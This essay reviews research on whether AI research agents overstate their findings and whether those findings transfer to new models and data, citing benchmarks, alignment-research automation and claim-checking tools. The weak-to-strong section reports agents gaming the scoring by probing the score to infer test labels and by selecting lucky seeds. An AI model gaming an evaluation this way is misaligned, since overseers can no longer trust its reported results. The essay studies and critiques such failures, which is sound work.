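*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) presents SciConBench, a benchmark of more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. For each question, an agent searches the web and writes a one-paragraph answer, while a filter blocks the review the question came from. Software then splits the agent's answer and the review's conclusion into single facts and compares them.

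If a share $s$ of the agent's facts has support in the review and a share $c$ contradicts it, precision is $p = s(1-c)$. Recall, $r$, is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's paragraph covers. The overall score for a question is

$$
F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}
$$

An agent that states ten facts, of which six are supported and one is contradicted, has a precision of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it covers half of the reviewers' facts, its $F_1$ is about 0.52.

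The best agent in the preprint, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, averaged 0.337, but only 6% of its facts contradicted the review. About 45% had support, and the other 49% did not appear in the review's abstract or plain-language summary. Those were the only parts given to the judge, so some of the missing facts could be true. Still, the contradictions were spread widely enough that 73% of the agent's conclusions contained at least one.

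In the September 2026 release of Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, well ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 0.324 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312. This release used 185 recent reviews and the preprint used 268, so part of the change in scores since the preprint could come from the questions. The dashboard now tests new models on a fixed set as well as on new reviews, which makes later comparisons easier.

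SciConBench scores qualifiers such as population only indirectly. The question usually names the patients, so an agent doesn't have to work out who its answer applies to. Before scoring, the benchmark's software also strips references to particular studies, so a finding "in this trial" reads the same as a general claim. The software tries to restore missing conditions, and doctors who checked a sample judged 96% of the extracted facts faithful. In one of the failures, it turned a benefit that "some studies" had noted into a general association.

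The doctors who labelled facts to test the automated judge had instructions to mark down overgeneralized claims. The judge's published prompt for recall is more lenient and allows an agent's conclusion to be broader than the reviewers' fact. If a review finds that a drug probably shortens colds in adults, and the agent writes that it probably shortens colds in everyone, the agent could get full recall for that fact and lose only precision. Since there is no separate score for population, an agent's $F_1$ could rise even if it overgeneralizes as often as before.

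Jung and colleagues read a sample of 30 conclusions and found that a common fault was merging findings about different outcomes or groups of patients into one broad statement. They also read 20 logs; 18 had errors in combining the evidence and 6 had errors in finding or choosing it. Some agents had picked studies of the wrong patients and then drawn conclusions that were too broad, a problem that better wording would not fix.

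### When the agent writes up its own experiment

An AI summarizing someone else's paper only has to keep the limits that a human has already stated, but a research agent reporting its own experiment has to recognize them first. The drift-detection agent tested six statistics and ruled out every internal signal. Its error was drawing too broad a conclusion from its own results, not dropping a qualifier from a source. None of these studies measures how often agents overgeneralize from their own experiments.

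The agent does have one advantage, since it chose the data and could look up every setting. Whether it uses that advantage depends on the scaffold. The AI Scientist writes its papers from its own notes, so its results are summarized from log to notes, from notes to paper and from paper to abstract. If each step drops a given qualifier 20% of the time, the qualifier reaches the abstract about 51% of the time (0.8³). The 20% is invented, and the steps may not be independent, but a later step cannot restore a dropped qualifier unless the agent goes back to the log. Luna and Sonnet 5 improved when given full documents, which suggests that going back would help.

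Peters and Chin-Yee's coding scheme would need changes to work on agents' papers. Machine learning papers often report results in the present tense, so the scheme would flag many ordinary sentences. Comparing the models, datasets and settings in each claim with those in the log would make more sense. In the sorting example, "Sorting raises a small model's accuracy on film reviews" is in the present tense but states two important limits that the past-tense "Sorting improved accuracy" leaves out.

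A limitations section can restore some of the missing limits, but its presence is weak evidence of care. An agent can copy a stock caveat, such as the example sentence in the guidelines for the 117 agent-written papers, without thinking about its own experiment. A caveat like "All our reviews were shorter than 300 words, so the gain may disappear on longer texts" would be more useful, because it names a possible effect modifier, text length. An auditor could look for caveats this specific, then check the log for failed runs and untested conditions that the section omits, and check the abstract for claims that ignore the limits stated in the section.

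## Whether findings made by agents hold on new models and data

Whether a finding holds elsewhere is a separate question from whether the agent worded its claim too broadly. Suppose the agent in the sorting example writes "Sorting raised accuracy by three points on these film reviews", and the gain then vanishes on legal contracts. The finding failed to transfer, but the agent did not overclaim, because it had claimed nothing about contracts. If it had written "Sorting improves accuracy", that would be an overclaim even if sorting later helped on every dataset anyone tried.

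In most published cases, humans tested whether the agents' findings held on new models or data and wrote the claims about them. These cases therefore provide evidence about whether agents' findings hold elsewhere, but little about whether the agents would have overstated them.

### A training method found on chat data

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was performance gap recovered (PGR):

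$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}
$$

Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. With invented figures, if the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the new method reaches 79.4%, the PGR is 19.4/20 = 0.97.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days on the task of predicting which of two chat answers people preferred, using a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97. Two of the study's researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23.

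The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the best score, 0.97, is partly a result of selection. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best, and some worked out test labels by changing one prediction and checking how the score changed. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the team disqualified the entries it caught gaming the task. Even so, results on data not used in the search are better evidence than that score.

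The human authors tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They allowed themselves to tune each method's settings but not to add or remove components. The better method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned method scored about half as much. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on coding.

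Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies on the strong model's judgments before any training, which are much less accurate on code. In transportability terms, the accuracy of those judgments is an effect modifier. They also write that the best method "successfully generalizes to both datasets". This is right about the direction of the effect, but the method recovered only half as large a share of the gap on coding as on chat.

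### No clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4

The human researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat preferences. Their best attempt gained half a point, which was within the noise.

In its summary, Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' "most effective", but according to the technical report, that method had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data. Neither document reports how the method that reached 0.97 performs on Sonnet 4. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against the headline result than the summary suggests.

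The method tries to correct the weak model's mistakes. It asks the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders, and combines the strength of that preference with the weak model's label. Suppose the weak model picks answer A and is right 70% of the time, while the strong model gives B a 90% chance. If the two err independently, the odds in favour of B are 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9 to 1, so the method favours B. If the strong model gives B only a 55% chance, the odds fall to about 0.5 to 1, and the method still favours A. If its preferences were that slight, the strong model would learn mostly from uncorrected labels.

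Wen and colleagues report that this happened on the production data. They suspect that they failed to draw out the model's preferences because they asked only for a one-letter answer and never let it reason first. The explanation fits how the method works, but they did not test it by obtaining a stronger signal and trying again. The model, data and training system all changed at once, so something else may also have contributed.

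This finding failed to transfer, but the human authors overclaimed little. They published the null result and warned that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with. Their broader conclusion, that automating such research is already practical, covers only problems with a measurable score.

### Shortcuts that survive a second test

A result that transfers successfully can also be misleading. When agents worked directly on the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak model. On the coding task, agents grouped solutions by the language model that had probably written them and learned which groups were more often right.

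Wen and colleagues had prepared additional tests for these tasks, using problems from a different maths competition and harder coding problems. Methods that exploited such patterns also passed these tests. A new test set can have harder questions and still contain the same shortcut, for example if the most common answer is still usually correct. Passing such a test would be weak evidence that a method of learning from a weaker supervisor is general, which is why Wen and colleagues recommend trying agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

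### A follow-up with several benchmarks at once

Narrow test sets are a likely cause of failed transfer. A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), changed that part of the design. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, though some of these were separate parts of the same benchmark.

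Each benchmark measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 19%, while one that closes 40% on each scores 40%. An ordinary average would rank the first method higher, at 54%.

On the benchmarks they were optimizing, the agents closed between 26% of the gap (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). The human authors then arranged three further tests:

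- On a withheld benchmark for each failure, the top method beat the untrained model in all ten cases.
- In Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents scenarios and talks to the trained model, the selected methods reduced the failure in almost every comparison.
- On models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the selected methods still beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. Some of these models came from another family, as when a method found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model moved to a 14-billion-parameter Phi model.

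Beating an untrained model is a fairly weak test, because a method could lose most of its effect and still pass. The withheld benchmarks also varied in how much they differed from the ones used during optimization. For power seeking, the withheld benchmark consisted of unseen games from a collection the agents had already optimized on. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the withheld benchmark tested an agent using tools, which is a much larger change.

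Petri is the cleanest of the three tests, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the withheld scores to choose which methods to audit and to try on larger models. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7, a statistically indistinguishable result. The last part of the optimization had raised the benchmark score but had no visible benefit in the audit. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, but the comparison covered only two failures, with four methods for each.

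### Whether the wider tests explain the better transfer

The best evidence comes from runs in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the variety of benchmarks. One team of agents optimized a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, its method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

They repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Each team optimized for one benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap across the three teams. On the benchmarks each team had not seen, the winning method's average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

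Optimizing several benchmarks therefore probably explains much of the transfer within the August study. It is harder to say how much it explains of the contrast with April, because the later agents also ran a newer model and worked on failures that already had well-tested remedies in the literature. Most of their methods also built training examples from the target model's own outputs, so a method could produce new examples when run on a larger model. And nobody tried a method found on a small model in production, which was the test that the April method failed.

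The August study also contains an overclaim unrelated to failed transfer. Anthropic summarizes the agents' fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's capability check rejected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be chance, but ten out of ten are hard to explain that way. Humans wrote both the summary and the more careful wording in the full report's appendix, which describes the check as ruling out a collapse.

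### The Claude Opus 4.8 experiment

In a separate experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

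This is evidence that an agent can find a useful fix for a large model when it searches on that model. It doesn't test transfer, because the agent optimized the same audit that produced the 65%, on the same early version of the model. The winning score is also the highest of dozens of noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall, and that they didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

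### Settings fitted to a short run or a small model

A finished program is harder to transfer than the idea behind it, because its settings may suit only the conditions in which the agents developed it. In *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents improved a program that trains a small language model, judging each version after at most ten minutes of training. The human researchers then ran six of the resulting programs and the original for an hour of training each, without further tuning.

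For a while the agents' programs did better. One reached a given quality with 43% less data than the original, and the four with a reported crossover point lost their lead between 42 and 51 minutes. By 60 minutes, all six were behind, with prediction errors between 0.9365 and 0.9765 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the original.

Part of the cause was the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. One program lowered it to zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning and had the same error at 60 minutes as at 30.

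According to the human-written heading for this result, such programs "can transfer far beyond the search horizon". That is accurate for a 30-minute run, but the text below the heading shows a limit: after an hour of training, any of the six would have produced a worse model. However, the agents' goal had been to reach a fixed, lower quality quickly or cheaply, not to produce the best model after an hour.

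The ideas did better when an agent could adapt them. Chen, Ge and colleagues gave a new search a library of the earlier discoveries and let it train for an hour. The resulting program reached 0.9112 with a model the same size as the original. They compared this program with the original one, not with the result of a search that lacked the library, so some of the gain may come from the extra searching.

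In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent spent about ten weeks developing an image classifier, first on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and then on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The model also grew from 5.8 million to 22 million parameters. The agent itself ran the experiments in both settings, and three findings reversed between them.

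| Change to the training | Effect on accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Effect on accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blend pairs of training images | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Soften the training labels | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Stop randomly skipping parts of the network | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

The result in the middle row is the least certain, since 0.13 points is only 13 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The dataset and the model size changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the reversals.

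Safdar and Saadeldin found that the agent kept its old settings for the new task without flagging that conditions had changed, and rechecked them only after a human told it to retune. It acted as though its CIFAR-10 findings held for the new task, so an agent can overgeneralize without writing a general claim. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest labelling each finding with the conditions in which the agent tested it, and repeating the most important tests when those conditions change.

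### Agents that reuse earlier findings

Two benchmarks from November 2026 examine how agents perform when they start from an earlier finding. In one of them, *Unsatz* (2026), an agent investigates a simulated world and writes a program describing it. A second agent receives that program and investigates a related world with the same underlying mechanism, while a third investigates the related world without the program. Across nine models and 35 such studies, agents with the program solved the related world six times and agents without it four times.

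That small difference is only weak evidence of whether correct findings transfer. The first agent had solved its own world in only six of the 35 studies, so most of the second agents received a wrong or incomplete account.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether lessons from earlier machine learning tasks help on later ones. The lessons improved Claude Code's outcome on about a third of 32 tasks, and the rest counted as negative transfer. They improved none of the four outcomes on one family of artificial tasks, even though those tasks were designed to share a structure.

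### From cells to patients

In medicine, the target population is usually patients, but the first experiments are done in cells. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that looked for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Its agents chose the hypotheses and analysed the data, and humans did the laboratory work.

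The agents proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye engulf and clear debris. In a second round of tests on cultured cells, the best candidate was ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for glaucoma. A May 2026 update reports publication in *Nature* and validation in primary human retinal cells. The result therefore held in cells closer to those in a patient, but this does not come close to showing that the drug preserves sight.

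The announcement calls ripasudil a "novel therapeutic candidate" in one place and a "novel dAMD treatment" in a heading. The evidence at the time came from cells, which supports calling it a candidate but not a treatment. The heading is therefore a human overclaim, and would remain one even if a clinical trial later succeeded.

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes a similar search at Stanford University, where the geneticist Gary Peltz is using the company's Co-Scientist system to look for drugs that slow or reverse scarring of the liver. Some of what doctors know about the safety of drugs already in use may carry over to a new disease, but evidence of benefit carries over less easily. Ripasudil, for example, treats glaucoma by acting near the front of the eye. To treat macular degeneration, enough of the drug would have to reach the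 retina at the back, and tests on retinal cells in a dish cannot show whether it would.

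## Checks that tie a claim to its evidence

It can take years to find out whether a drug candidate works in patients or a training method works in production. Comparing an agent's conclusion with the data, code and plans behind it can reveal some faults much earlier.

Suppose the agent in the sorting example writes, "Sorting improves accuracy by five points." This claim may have several faults, each of which needs a different check. The results table may show a gain of only three points. The agent may have fixed a bug between the random-order runs and the sorted ones. It may have dropped some failed runs, or tried only one way of analysing the rest. It may never have tried sorting on the legal contracts that a reader has in mind.

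| Fault | What goes in | What the check computes | What comes out | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported result | The claim, tables, code and log | Whether the records support the claim | A verdict on the claim | A faithful report of a bad experiment |
| Confounding | Treatment, outcome and recorded confounders | An adjusted effect and the similarity of the groups | An estimate with a grade | Confounders that nobody recorded |
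| Narrow sample | The planned runs and other reasonable analyses | Whether any runs are missing and whether the result survives other choices | A list of gaps and exceptions | Anything that all the runs have in common |
| Untested target population | The agent's explanation and data from a new condition | Whether the explanation predicts the right direction there | A pass or a flag | A wrong explanation that predicts correctly |

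### Comparing a claim with its own tables

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a software library that checks written claims against reported results. An AI agent first translates the claim into a fixed declaration of which quantities to compare, on which cases, in which direction and with what tolerance. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic, so the same declaration and table of results always give the same verdict. The possible verdicts are that the claim holds, that the table contradicts it, or that the result is inconclusive.

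One claim in their test is that a measure called LCA distance predicts image classifiers' accuracy on four named datasets better than ordinary accuracy does. The reported correlations support this on all four. On a fifth dataset, ordinary accuracy has the higher correlation, at 0.980 compared with 0.582 for LCA distance. The claim explicitly excludes that dataset, so ARATest records a documented boundary. If the claim had covered image datasets in general, the same result would have produced the verdict "over_claim".

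He and colleagues tried the library on 243 claims from 33 research records, most of them compiled from published papers. Only 54 claims (22%) received a faithful declaration with evidence attached. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violations and 14 were inconclusive. Two of the violations exposed errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed, and four others came from mistakes in the compiled records.

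ARATest also caught all 553 errors that He and colleagues planted in tables, with no false alarms on 19 sound controls. A language model given the same evidence caught 342, and one with a calculator caught 319. ARATest could catch every planted error because finding one is simple arithmetic once the declaration is right. Translating claims is harder, and most of the 243 claims were not successfully translated.

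A claim can pass this kind of check and still be far too broad. If an agent's results table has only one row, showing that sorting improved accuracy on film reviews, nothing in the table contradicts the claim "Sorting improves accuracy." If the agent had also tested legal contracts and found no gain, the same claim could earn an "over_claim" verdict. The check is therefore strictest for agents that test the most conditions. ARATest has no test for generalization yet, and He and colleagues state that a pass supports a claim only for the cases checked.

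The library can also send an agent to rerun published code with new random seeds, a different row order, one changed setting, or data that contain no real effect. In six such tests on the code of two papers, four claims held and two results were inconclusive. These reruns can show that a result depended on a lucky seed, but they don't test the method on a new real dataset.

Tables also don't show how an agent chose what to report. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for faults such as biased benchmark choice in AI-written papers. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. Given the log and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, and its F1 score, which balances missed faults against false alarms, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Logs helped most with faults in the choice of benchmarks, metrics and results, while code helped reveal incorrect implementations.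 Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code.

The organization of an agent's log may also affect how well an auditor can check its claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an agent that files its evidence at structured checkpoints. The same auditor was better at identifying deliberately corrupted claims from this agent's records than from those of other agents.

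### Checking for confounding

A confounded comparison misleads even when it is reported accurately. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes oci-agent, a scaffold that Netflix uses to estimate effects when it cannot run an experiment. A human supplies a plan that names the treatment, outcome and likely confounders. A language model then fills in a prepared notebook, in which fixed code estimates each person's probability of receiving the treatment and uses a doubly robust method to estimate the effect.

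The notebook also tests whether the comparison is fair. Treated and untreated people should differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations on each recorded characteristic, possibly after reweighting. Each person's estimated probability of treatment should lie between 0.1 and 0.9, a practical version of the overlap condition within the study. The language model then acts as a critic and grades the estimate.

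Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the true effect in nine of ten simulated datasets with this scaffold. When the same model had only the plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file, its answers did not correlate with the truth, but this is a weak baseline because the model could not run code. Chou and colleagues also let the model write and run its own analysis without the scaffold. The scaffold was still more accurate and gave better calibrated intervals.

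Another test used data from a job-training programme that had raised earnings by $1,794 in a randomized experiment. It replaced the experiment's control group with people from one of two general surveys, who differed greatly from the trainees. A raw comparison made training appear to cut earnings by $15,205 with one survey and $8,498 with the other. The scaffold's median error was 52% of the true effect on the harder version and 19% on the easier one. On the harder version, the critic did not approve the estimate in 19 of 20 replications, so a user would have known not to rely on it.

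When overlap is poor, the scaffold trims the data by dropping people whose probability of treatment is too low or too high, which changes the population the estimate describes. Suppose 90% of a service's members have a 1% chance of trying a new feature, and trying it would raise their chance of staying subscribed by 0.5 percentage points. The other 10% have a 30% chance of trying it and would gain 4 points. The average effect over all members is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85 points. Trimming at 0.1 removes the first group, and the estimate becomes 4 points. That is correct for the remaining tenth of members but nearly five times the average for everyone.

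Trimming makes the comparison more credible by narrowing the target population, so the conclusion must apply only to that narrower population. The scaffold instructs the critic to include this caveat in its report.

Netflix faced this problem when it studied whether a new type of entertainment kept members subscribed, because most members had a tiny probability of trying it. The scaffold's estimate was a quarter of the one Sonnet 4.6 had produced with its own regression. The smaller estimate may well be closer to the truth, since early adopters probably differ from other members, but nobody knows the true effect. All of these checks also depend on the plan's list of confounders. If enthusiasm for the service affects both viewing and renewal, and nobody recorded it, the groups can look balanced even though the estimate is wrong.

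### Finding missing runs and untried analyses

*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes that a human approve a "study contract" before an agent starts. The contract fixes the question, data, methods to compare, metrics, expected runs and required evidence. It also includes rules for how the agent may adapt the study. Software later compares the contract with what the agent did.

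If the contract lists 24 training runs and only 20 succeed, the record must still account for all 24. This matters in the sorting example because sorting might make training more likely to collapse. A reader who sees only the successful runs may find them consistent, even if all four missing runs used sorted data.

Waks and Glocker built eight pairs of study files, each with a sound version and one containing a planted fault. A program with access to the contract caught all eight faults and blocked none of the sound versions. Eighteen language models judged the same files without the full contract. At least 16 of them flagged each of the six faults that left a visible contradiction, but only two flagged an undeclared data split and only one flagged a missing results file. A missing file may be a serious gap under one contract and irrelevant under another, so a model without the full contract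 often cannot tell whether it matters.

The program also had a rule written for each fault, while the language models did not. Waks and Glocker have not compared the two when both have the same information, so it is unclear how much the program contributed and how much the contract did.

Repeating an analysis in many defensible ways can show whether a claim depends on the method chosen, which a list of planned runs cannot. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a scaffold for brain-scan studies that can repeat an analysis this way. One hypothesis was that schizophrenia alters connections between brain networks more than connections within them. Half of the 24 comparisons supported it, but all of that support came from two of the four connectivity measures. Chen and colleagues recorded the claim as "qualified" and named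 the condition on which it depends.

All of these analyses used the same 363 people. If every analysis had supported the hypothesis, it would have been robust to the choice of method, but the analyses would not have shown whether it holds in another group of patients.

Fa and Culjak (2026) show in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* how easily an agent can find an analysis that suits its instructions. They gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to show no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible analytic choices.

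For each extra 10 units of vitamin D, the first agent estimated a depression score 0.045 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.068 to 0.023 points lower. On the same scale, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the results conflict less than the agents' conclusions do. The second agent failed to detect a tiny association, but it did not show that there is none.

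Fa and Culjak propose that no result should count as complete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Such attempts used to take a lot of work, but an agent can run them with little more effort than the original analysis. Journals could also ask reviewers to have an agent try to break a submission's main claim. Fa and Culjak have not tested whether this would reduce false or overbroad claims.

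POPPER, an earlier system, designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and combines the results. It converts each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence unrelated to the E-value for confounding. If there is no real effect, each e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier results were. The chance that the product of the e-values ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the agent can keep testing without inflating its rate of false positives. POPPER judged hypotheses as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians did and took a fraction of the time.

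That guarantee covers errors due to chance but not confounding, and POPPER only analyses existing databases. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments that could distinguish between competing explanations. For a claim about other populations, the most informative experiment tests the claim where it seems most likely to fail.

### Holding back a general claim

Even when nobody has run that experiment, a scaffold can limit what the agent writes. Without validation at an outside hospital, a study contract would block a claim about several hospitals but could still allow one about the benchmark. The part of the software that blocks such claims is a prototype.

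Reviewers may not need a contract to notice this fault. In Waks and Glocker's test, 17 of the 18 language models flagged a claim of external generalization that rested only on internal evidence. But the prompt had listed that fault among those to look for, and the test included only one such case. The result shows that models can spot an obvious mismatch when asked, but not that an agent would avoid one in its own paper.

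Brain Researcher similarly bars an agent from describing a result as causal, clinically predictive or externally valid without the corresponding evidence. For example, if a result holds under several ways of dividing the brain into regions, the agent can call it robust to that choice but not externally valid. A claim that passes the internal checks but still needs outside replication can be marked "deferred".

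Chen and colleagues print one record from an earlier project, in which a model predicted behaviour from brain scans with a correlation of 0.190. The correlation fell to 0.105 after adjustment for demographics and IQ, below the level required to call the result robust to those factors. The record marks the prediction as accepted but limits it to one group of young adults, with the note "internal validation only". It also lists the next evidence required, a replication in a dataset of older people.

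The automated review has missed a serious error. After a server fault, a general coding agent took over part of the schizophrenia analysis and counted every significant result as support for the hypothesis, including those in the wrong direction. Support looked nearly universal until a human inspected the code. Chen and colleagues then added a check on the direction of results. In a later test on 60 constructed cases, the review accepted none of the 16 invalid ones, but with so few cases, the true rate of accepting invalid ones could be as high as 19%.

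Chen and colleagues measured large gains in other areas. With Brain Researcher, models chose the right analysis tool first in 93.6% of tasks, up from 23.3%, and the share of claims with verifiable citations rose from 4.6% to 22.0%. Neither figure measures whether the rule on wording reduces overgeneralization.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, suggests pairing each claim with a stronger one that the evidence does not support. If the claim is that the drug ripasudil helped retinal cells in the laboratory, the paired "non-claim" might be that it preserves patients' sight. Li uses the term "claim-evidence gap" for the mismatch between the support a claim needs and the support it has. A researcher can close the gap by collecting more evidence, weakening the claim, narrowing its range or presenting it as a possibility.

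Li's proposal to pair each claim with a non-claim is purely conceptual. It would force a writer to name a specific limit, whereas ARATest ties a claim to reported numbers and a study contract ties it to a pre-approved plan. The pairing depends on the writer choosing the right non-claim. An agent could satisfy the format without helping anyone by writing "not proven for all of machine learning" after every experiment.

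### Testing an explanation at a new condition

Rules on wording can keep a claim narrow, but they cannot reveal whether a wider one would be true. Eulig proposes a cheap test that starts from the agent's explanation of its result. In the sorting example, it would work as follows:

1. Extract the stated explanation. The agent writes that sorting helps because each training batch then contains texts of similar length.
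2. Derive a prediction with a direction, for a condition that the agent did not use to support the claim. If the explanation is right, the gain should be smaller with one text per batch than with 32.
3. Find existing results for that condition, or run the experiment.
4. Compare them with the prediction. If the gain is still three points with one text per batch, a human should review the claim before anyone accepts it.

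The rival explanation, that short texts are easier, predicts no such drop, so the extra experiment helps decide between the two explanations. Another run on film reviews at the original batch size would not help decide between them.

In the detector experiment, this check flagged four of the seven faulty runs using data the agents already had. Eulig flagged the other three with a companion check, which used the agents' own data to recalculate the measure known to be valid. The companion check works only when someone already knows the right measure, so it suits replications better than new discoveries.

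Together the checks flagged all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the runs, so this result doesn't show how many new cases they would catch.

One of the four flags was due to noise, because the reversal at 25 metres that triggered it disappeared in Eulig's pooled data. The comparison in the last step therefore needs a margin of error, and a flag should lead to a review instead of an automatic rejection.

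The outcome also depends heavily on who derives the prediction. The three agents that the companion check caught had given the electron's compact shower as their explanation. That explanation arguably predicted a difference at 25 metres, where their data showed a tie, so a different reader might have flagged them with the first check alone.

A wrong explanation can still pass these checks. If it has an even chance of predicting the right direction at each new condition, and the conditions are independent, it will pass three checks in a row one time in eight. A pass is also weak evidence about conditions unlike the ones tested. For example, a correct prediction at a different batch size would not establish that sorting helps with legal contracts. Nobody can run the check on future models, either.

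### Warning the agent against overclaiming

The easiest safeguard to add is a prompt. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a simulated research community in which six agents run experiments and publish papers for one another. The software occasionally reminds the agents not to overstate their findings. Every 50 rounds, it also makes each established agent review its own work from the viewpoint of an outside human expert.

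Each review has a random topic, and one possible topic is overclaiming. The prompt for that topic has the agent consider whether it dismissed "an entire method class" based on one run, which was essentially the error in the drift-detection project. The prompt then requires advice on how to avoid overclaiming and overgeneralization in future.

Du and Chung tested Station without these reviews and without its supervisor, an agent that stops the others from changing direction too soon. The share of a published paper's findings that the agents rediscovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. This drop is evidence that the two mechanisms together help agents persist with a problem. It does not show whether the warning works, because Du and Chung removed both mechanisms at once and did not measure overclaiming.

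Many agents may never have received the overclaiming prompt at a review. The pool contains at least nine topics, so if each is equally likely, an agent that completes three reviews has at most about a 30% chance of receiving that prompt. The evidence on prompts for summaries is also mixed. A general request for accuracy backfired in most models, but more specific instructions helped.

### How common external checks are

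Few published systems include a check that is independent of the agent. In 2026, Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 working research systems, nearly all of them built on language models. Nine run a closed loop, in which results feed back into the next round of research. In seven of these, the loop only reruns experiments mechanically. The eighth validates its results, according to its developers, but has no outside check. The ninth, a materials-science system that predates language-model agents, is the only one with external validation inside the loop, which it gets from physical measurements.

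Ding and colleagues call these rates "directional", partly because two readers sometimes disagreed on how to classify a system's autonomy. They agreed more often on what each system releases. About 83% of the systems publish their code, but only 38% publish the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, so an outside auditor would have no log to read for the other 15 systems.
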